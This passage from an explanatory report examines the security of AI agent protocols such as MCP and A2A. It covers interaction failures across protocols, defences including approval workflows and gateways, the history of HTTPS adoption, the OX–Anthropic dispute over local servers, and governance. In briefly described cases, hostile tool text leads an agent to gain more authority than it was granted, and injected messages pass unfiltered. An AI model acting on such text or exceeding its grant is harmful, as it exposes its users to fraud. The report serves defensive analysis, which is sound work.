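The firm could secure every connection separately and still be vulnerable when the connections interact. In June 2026, Zheng and colleagues checked 43 security requirements across eight combinations of agent protocols and found sequences of events that broke 30 of the requirements. In one sequence, hostile text from an MCP tool caused an agent to receive more authority through A2A than its original grant allowed, and neither protocol's log covered the whole sequence.

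Verifying an agent's identity did not stop it from passing on hostile text or too much authority. Of the five protocols, the Agent Network Protocol had the strongest built-in security, including a way to verify agents' identities. Yet three of the four requirements failed when Zheng and colleagues combined it with MCP, and three failed when they combined it with A2A.

Zheng and colleagues chose the requirements themselves, combined protocols only in pairs, and examined sequences of limited length, so the 30 failures do not mean that 70 per cent of real systems are insecure. A failure shows that the modelled rules allow something unsafe, but a pass is weaker evidence because a longer sequence might still break the requirement.

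Written rules also help little if the software does not enforce them. The version of MCP that Zheng and colleagues studied required servers to clean up tool results before returning them, but five hostile test messages passed through its official software unchanged. The building firm should ask its supplier which program prevents an email from authorising a payment, then send itself a harmless fake invoice to test that program.

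### What the protections cost

Approval works only if the bookkeeper gets few enough requests to read each one. In Progent's main tests, only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval. At that rate, an agent that proposed 80 changes a day would ask her about five times. A firm that often dealt with new suppliers might need many more approvals.

The test results suggest that most attacks would still fail if she approved everything without looking. But the firm would be relying on a language model not to propose a dangerous rule, and Progent was designed to avoid relying on a model's judgement. The finding that human review stopped every attack may also be optimistic, since someone reviewing rules for a security study is probably more alert than a bookkeeper at the end of the month.

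When security rules block work, firms come under pressure to loosen them, as telephone operators did when their customers lost service abroad. The building firm could apply its strictest rules to payments and to sending data outside the firm, and let the agent look up orders with fewer checks. Stronger protection can also cost more. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL makes the model process nearly three times as much text.

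Finally, central checkpoints can fail. If SAGA's Provider went offline, agents could use the tokens they already held but could not obtain new ones. A gateway that stored many companies' tokens would also attract thieves, as Drift did. The building firm has to decide what happens when its own payment gateway stops working. If payments then go through unchecked, an attacker has a reason to take the gateway offline. It would be safer to stop the agent's payments and have the bookkeeper pay urgent invoices by hand.

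## Can agent protocols be secured before they become fixed?

Agent protocols can probably still be secured before they become fixed, but doing so is getting harder. In July 2026 MCP's maintainers broke compatibility with earlier versions to make servers easier to run at scale, so they can evidently still make large changes. They have been more cautious about breaking compatibility to improve security, and have told developers to expect fewer breaking changes from now on.

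Bucknall and colleagues argue that a lack of technology rarely delays security. On the internet, engineers usually had a working protection many years before most people used it. Practical obstacles included the cost of installing it and the need to keep old systems working. The economic incentives were also weak, because a company gains little by paying for some protections until others pay too, and a secure product has to compete with an insecure one that everybody already has. Telephone operators had the same reasons for ignoring MAPsec and leaving Diameter's encryption switched off.

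### How long the internet took

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, had no encryption when its first version was published as a standard in 1996. Anyone on the route between a reader and a website could read or alter the page. Engineers standardised an encrypted version, HTTPS, in 2000, but for years mostly sites that took payments used it, because the card industry required them to. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default.

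To use HTTPS, a website needed a certificate, a file that proves it controls its address. Certificates cost money, and even specialists found them hard to install. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with ending the delay in adoption. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and simpler to get, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

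*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for between 30 and 45 per cent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 and between 95 and 99 per cent by about 2020, after which the share hardly rose. When the Chrome team contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic, it found that for many of them the switch wasn't especially hard, but they hadn't got round to it. In October 2026, 26 years after the HTTPS standard, Chrome started asking all users for permission before making an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

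Other protections have had less success. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that the internet's directory of names has given it a genuine address, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10 per cent. RPKI, which helps network operators check one another's claims about which addresses they can reach, has only recently reached 50 per cent coverage. Bucknall and colleagues add IPv6, a replacement for the internet's addressing system that dates from 1998 and serves about half of users. IPv6 shows how much incompatibility can disadvantage the first adopters, though it isn't mainly a security measure.

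I would expect these protections to spread at different speeds, because they reward early adopters differently.

A website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors immediately, but DNSSEC helps only if the website signs its DNS records and the visitor's DNS resolver checks the signatures. Requiring a login on an MCP server is more like adopting HTTPS. Recording every company in a chain of delegation would be more like adopting DNSSEC, because each company would have to sign the record and the recipient would have to check the signatures.

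Bucknall and colleagues "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP", but they argue that the conditions for one are present. The surveys of open servers and faulty logins suggest that a deficit may already exist, though they partly reflect owners who ignored protections MCP already offered.

Securing agent protocols may also be harder than the history of HTTPS suggests. By 2000 the web had a finished protection and needed only to adopt it. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that many problems with agents, including models' susceptibility to hostile text, have no robust technical solution yet, so there is no fix whose adoption a mandate or a browser-style warning could encourage.

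### Growth and the July 2026 break

The count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026 came about 15 months after the protocol's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. In July Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers. That was four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same code repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but the growth is probably real.

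A small network with one owner can change its protocol all at once. On 1 January 1983 the managers of ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled its original protocol, leaving only TCP/IP. Nobody can do that to MCP, because thousands of unrelated owners run the servers.

The July revision came closest to this. Earlier versions required a remote server to track a continuing session with each client, which made it awkward to spread the work over many machines. The maintainers removed sessions altogether, which they described as a foundational change that "needed a clean break" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) covered the cost to advertising companies. But the old version did not stop working that day, since clients can still support servers that use it.

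Companies that run large MCP servers, including Intuit and Netlify, welcomed the change because it made their services easier to expand. Their response fits the economic half of Bucknall and colleagues' argument. Developers will accept having to rebuild a server if they can see a benefit, but the person paying for better security often can't see the improvement.

The maintainers do not intend to make breaking changes routinely. Before July, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP had no formal policy on removing features. Now at least twelve months must pass between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. Developers need this assurance before they invest in a protocol, but it also means that an insecure feature could stay in the specification for a year after the decision to retire it.

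### Four versions of authorisation

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic released MCP, without the authorisation scheme it has now |
| March 2025 | An optional scheme let programs register themselves with a server automatically |
| November 2025 | A new registration method became the recommended one, and the old one became optional |
| July 2026 | The maintainers marked the old method for removal but kept it for compatibility |

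Most web services have developers register their programs in advance. According to slides presented at the IETF, the body that maintains most internet protocols, this is impossible when the developer has no prior relationship with the service. Automatic registration solved this problem for MCP clients, which may connect to servers their developers have never heard of.

Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary* explains that a server's login service had to offer a public interface so that programs could register themselves. Many developers of MCP servers lacked the expertise to run one safely, which helps to explain the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found.

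Under the replacement, a developer publishes a short file about the program at a web address they control, and that address becomes the program's identifier. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change describes trust as flowing "from the client's domain". An impostor can still publish a file at his own address, but he can't publish one at a well-known company's address without breaking into its website.

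The old method remains because some login services don't support the new one. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it as deprecated, so new software should avoid it, but under the twelve-month rule it cannot be removed before July 2027. It may stay longer than that, since an older way of connecting to remote servers began to be phased out in March 2025 and was still in the specification 16 months later.

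The July revision tightened another check in stages. A login service can now include its name when it sends an approval, and the client must then confirm that this is the service it meant to use. If the name is missing, the client may accept the approval without this check. The maintainers have announced that clients will be expected to reject such approvals in a future version. MAPsec had a similar fallback for networks that had not adopted it, but nobody could announce when it would end.

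This history complicates the advice to secure a protocol early. MCP's maintainers added authorisation within about four months of launch, but chose a method that developers could not use safely. If they had made this method compulsory, there would have been fewer open servers but more faulty logins, and the method would have been harder to replace.

### The dispute over local servers

MCP's official software trusts the settings file that starts a local server, and in April 2026 OX Security and Anthropic disagreed in public over whether it should. OX argued that outsiders can often change those settings. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that OX's researchers ran their own commands on six live services, sent developers more than 30 reports, and obtained at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. OX blamed the shared design rather than the individual products,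 because anyone who built on the official software inherited the same behaviour.

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical commentary, quotes Anthropic's reply that the design "does represent a secure default". Two other makers of agent software gave OX similar answers, and one of them, LangChain, said application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input.

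MCP's security policy follows the same reasoning. According to Model Context Protocol, a malicious local server can already run code once someone starts it, so the official software does not try to protect the client and server from each other. Anyone who wants to confine a local server must use other means.

OX proposed that the official software should start only servers whose developers had published an approved description, or run only commands on a fixed list. It said that a single change would protect every product built on the software. The first proposal would have stopped existing local servers from starting, and this disruption would have spread through the same software as the protection. Bucknall and colleagues add that the makers of client applications would have had to enforce the first proposal.

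Anthropic's assumption is reasonable for the bookkeeper's own computer, but much less so for an online service that lets customers configure software on its machines. Developers of such services should check what customers enter, as Anthropic says. But when many developers make the same mistake with the same software, it is reasonable to ask for a safer default. Anthropic could perhaps have applied one to new projects and given existing ones a year to adapt.

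OX sells security software, and its larger numbers should be read cautiously. It reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable copies, but downloads don't show how many systems are exposed. The six services are better evidence. Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* reports that guidance from US security agencies in May and June 2026 also treated the local launch method and optional authentication as structural risks.

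### Who could require a change?

MCP's two lead maintainers have the most direct power over the specification. They hold their positions for life and have the final say over MCP's direction, and only they can propose changes to how the project is governed. Six core maintainers under them make technical decisions.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over MCP in December 2025, left this arrangement in place. The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and companies buy membership in tiers. The top tier, which the charter limits to eight members, consists of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board, and the second tier shares one seat, so the eight companies hold eight of the nine votes. Members below the second tier have no vote. The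 eight companies also appoint every member of the technical committee.

Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the foundation's original projects, so each can veto changes to its charter for the first three years. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the IETF, where a committee of ten randomly selected participants fills many of the senior positions, and participants can petition to remove a leader. Influence is also uneven at the IETF, where the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of its draft documents from 2010 to 2019.

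Concentrated control could help security, since a few people can agree on a strict rule faster than thousands can. Bucknall and colleagues accept this and do not accuse anyone of abusing the power, but they worry that leaders could refuse a security measure that didn't suit their employers, and that outsiders could not remove them. Even a strict rule would bind only developers who chose to follow it, because the foundation cannot switch off a server that ignores the specification.

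The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative has so far supported a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and a request for comments on their security. NIST's standards are generally voluntary. The ITU, whose predecessor standardised SS7, has also begun work on agents. Sharma and colleagues want 3GPP to standardise the warnings about faulty tools that they propose for telephone networks.

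Official backing does not guarantee that anyone will use a standard. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization and CCITT developed a rival to TCP/IP, with support from the European Community, national telephone administrations and companies such as IBM. It took years of negotiation and became too complicated to implement easily. By the early 1990s many of the committees working on it were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. NIST may have more influence if it works on the protocols developers already use, as its initiative does.

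Large buyers can make a voluntary standard compulsory for their suppliers. The card industry required encryption for online payments long before most of the web used it. A bank could similarly refuse payment requests from agents whose tokens did not name both the agent and the person it acted for. Big companies already have some influence over MCP, whose July revision made authorisation fit the login systems they use. But a buyer mainly protects itself, and the building firm would benefit only if suppliers gave small customers the same version.

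The firm would get the defaults in popular products without having to ask for them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that MCP's official software could alert users when an agent connects to an unverified server. Chrome's experience suggests starting with the riskiest connections. Google made its permission request universal only when nearly all public pages used HTTPS, and in an earlier trial the median user saw less than one warning a week. About four in ten of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no authentication, so warning about every one would soon train people to click through. People would find it easier to take warnings seriously if they appeared only for servers that handle payments or private records.

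### Do agents have anything like a telephone number?

Ofcom could ban leasing because it controls the supply of British numbers, and operators had to accept its conditions to keep their numbers. Agents also depend on several things that someone controls, but none of them gives a single authority the same power.

| What agents need | Who controls it | Why the control is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| A web address and certificate, for remote servers | Address registries, certificate issuers and browser makers | Both are cheap, and they show who controls an address but not whether that person is honest |
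| A place in a directory of tools | The company or foundation that runs the directory | Users can often install tools from elsewhere |
| A language model | The companies that develop models | Anyone can download some capable models and run them privately |
| Accounts with banks, mail providers and other services | Those services | Each service controls only its own accounts |

Certificates show how much a private company can achieve by controlling a list. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on a particular type of issuer key. Websites that have not replaced theirs by then will open with a full-page warning. Google needs no legal power for this, because few websites can risk losing Chrome's users. Its reach is also wider than Ofcom's, which is limited to British numbers.

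Directories of tools could become similarly important. Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, a tiny share of the total, but millions of people use them every day. If Anthropic required every listed server to pass a security test, developers would have a strong reason to comply. This would work well only if other directories did the same. MCP's own registry has put off scanning servers' code until a later version, and OX reports that nine of the eleven registries it tried accepted a malicious test entry.

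Accounts are probably the closest equivalent to Global Titles, because an agent needs access to a bank to pay a fraudster. The bank can refuse an agent without proving that the agent has done harm, much as Ofcom can punish leasing without proving misuse. The bank may also have to bear some of the losses from fraud, which gives it a stronger reason to act than a Global Title lessor had. But thousands of services would have to make this decision separately, and a service that wanted more customers might accept agents that others had refused.

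A registration scheme such as SAGA would deliberately create a scarce resource. If banks and mail providers accepted only registered agents, whoever ran the register could set conditions and expel owners who lent their agents out. A private company with that much power might favour its own products, whereas a public regulator would have to explain its decisions. Even a regulator might not act early. Ofcom had allocated British mobile numbers for years before it banned operators from leasing them.
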